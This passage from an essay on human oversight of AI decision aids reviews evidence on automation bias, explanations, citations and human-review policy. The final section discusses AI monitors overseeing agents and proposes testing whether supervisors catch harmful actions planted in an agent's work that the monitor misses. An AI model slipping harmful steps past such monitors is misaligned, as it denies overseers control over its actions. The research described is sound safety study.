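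Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 736 decisions, the doctors corrected 110 that had been wrong and changed 23 from right to wrong. Doctors adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own 64.6% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. They were far from deferring blindly, but they gave up a right answer in about a third of the cases where the model contradicted it.

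Results from pathology were less encouraging. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, with 25% as the key threshold. Across 560 assessments with AI advice, they moved their estimates to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times, and 38 of those changes replaced a right judgement with a wrong one. Time pressure made such mistakes larger but not more frequent.

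A person working with a model doesn't always do better than the model alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials with doctors. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnosis. In the other two, AI improved doctors' performance, but doctors with AI were not clearly better than AI alone. The formula predicts this pattern when a reviewer overturns too many of a good model's right answers.

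The closest evidence for the benefits agency comes from Los Angeles, where researchers evaluated a chatbot that explains benefit rules and cites its sources. According to its developer, Nava PBC, the evaluation included a randomised trial in which 125 caseworkers answered hypothetical questions based on real clients' experiences. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that the chatbot improved accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains in the most difficult scenarios. In a 14-week pilot with real work, however, use tended to decline over time, which would limit the chatbot's effect on errors. These caseworkers were also using AI to answer questions, not checking decisions that an AI had already recommended.

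In the aircraft, dermatology and pathology experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. A caseworker who sees the recommendation first has no judgement of their own to compare it with, so automation bias could be worse in an ordinary office. The agency could have caseworkers decide first on the riskiest claims, but this would save them little time.

### What explanations and displayed confidence do

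An explanation helps if the reviewer uses it to check the recommendation, but does harm if it only makes the recommendation more persuasive. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In another study it cites, explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

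Chanda and colleagues found the same danger with citations. When doctors had the right answer and the model had a wrong one, the doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought no citation supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign supportive citations, so other features of the questions may explain part of the gap.

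The doctors had good reason to take citations seriously. The model was right on 92.9% of the questions where most doctors thought a citation supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. Errors are harder to catch when a source appears to support a wrong answer. For example, after the savings limit was cut to $10,000, the claims assistant might recommend approving someone with $14,000 and cite the old regulation. A caseworker who checks only that the citation matches the recommendation will approve the claim. The agency could guard against this by having ordinary software show whether each cited rule is still in force.

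Information about a system's reliability can help people who know how to use it. West Point cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6% of the time when they described it as still being tested. A comparison group from the public changed their answers at almost the same rate under both descriptions. A confidence percentage beside each recommendation might have a different effect from a general description. If the assistant were badly calibrated, the percentage would mislead even a well-trained caseworker.

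### The dispute over human oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that these policies depend on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If they can't, he argues, the policies do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to the person who checks it, and both the agency and the supplier can blame that person when something goes wrong. In *Green* (Hindi, 2025), he adds that reviewers are often "on a tight schedule", with many cases to get through.

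The benefits agency could easily fit his description. It could buy an assistant with a 4% error rate, tell the public that a caseworker makes every final decision, and end up with 9,760 errors a year instead of 8,000, and its five overworked caseworkers would take the blame.

One reply is that people are less passive than critics fear. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, finds no sign of over-reliance and cites evidence from Virginia that a risk tool's influence on judges declined over time. In a study of 62 judges, some got better results than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because they used relevant facts that it did not. Others did worse, partly because they jailed people for having an out-of-state address, which predicted little. This answers only part of Green's argument, because a judge who ignores a tool may be no better at spotting its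 mistakes than one who always follows it.

A stronger reply is that the design of human review affects how well it works. The dermatologists and the Los Angeles caseworkers became more accurate with AI, and training may explain why the cadets were harder to mislead. Unlike a model, a named official can also explain a decision, correct it and answer for it.

Appeals are a further check, because the claimant often knows facts the reviewer doesn't. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists legal and political challenges to government benefits systems. In Idaho and Arkansas, challengers with full access succeeded against algorithms used in Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. In Indiana, a challenge to automated welfare decisions failed without access. The cases are not a random sample, so they don't prove that access decides the result. But a claimant who can't find out why the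 assistant recommended refusal will struggle to show that the recommendation was wrong.

The experiments support Green's claim that agencies should not assume oversight works, but do not justify removing the reviewer. Green wants agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. The benefits agency could produce much of that evidence during a pilot by measuring *c* and *o*. If review failed to reduce serious errors, the agency would have to change the review, restrict the assistant or decide the claims without it.

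### Agents that act faster than people can read

All these experiments tested people who were checking one recommendation at a time. An agent might take 30 steps to handle a claim, such as opening records, requesting documents and writing letters. At 200,000 claims a year, that is 6 million steps. Approving them at 10 seconds each would take ten caseworkers working full time, and few would still be reading carefully by the end of a day.

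If the agency requires approval only for steps with serious consequences, such as releasing money, an early mistake may already have affected every step before the approval. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) warns that an agent's wrong judgement can become embedded in a chain of actions, evaluations and new plans. If the agent misread a claimant's income at step 3, the payment at step 30 could still look consistent with the file. Delaying each payment by a day would give people time to check some of the earlier steps, but claimants would wait longer for help.

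Military users face the same problem with less time. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps used the Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets, with only 20 people and performed comparably to a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 support staff. In the war against Iran, the system reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Fewer people with less time for each target have fewer chances to notice a mistake.

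A second AI system could watch the agent and alert a person when something looks wrong. The person would then depend on the monitor and might miss anything it failed to flag. Kahn and colleagues could not measure this kind of automation bias because their participants could act only after receiving advice. Researchers would need to plant harmful actions in an agent's work, have the monitor miss some of them, and count how many of those the supervisors caught.
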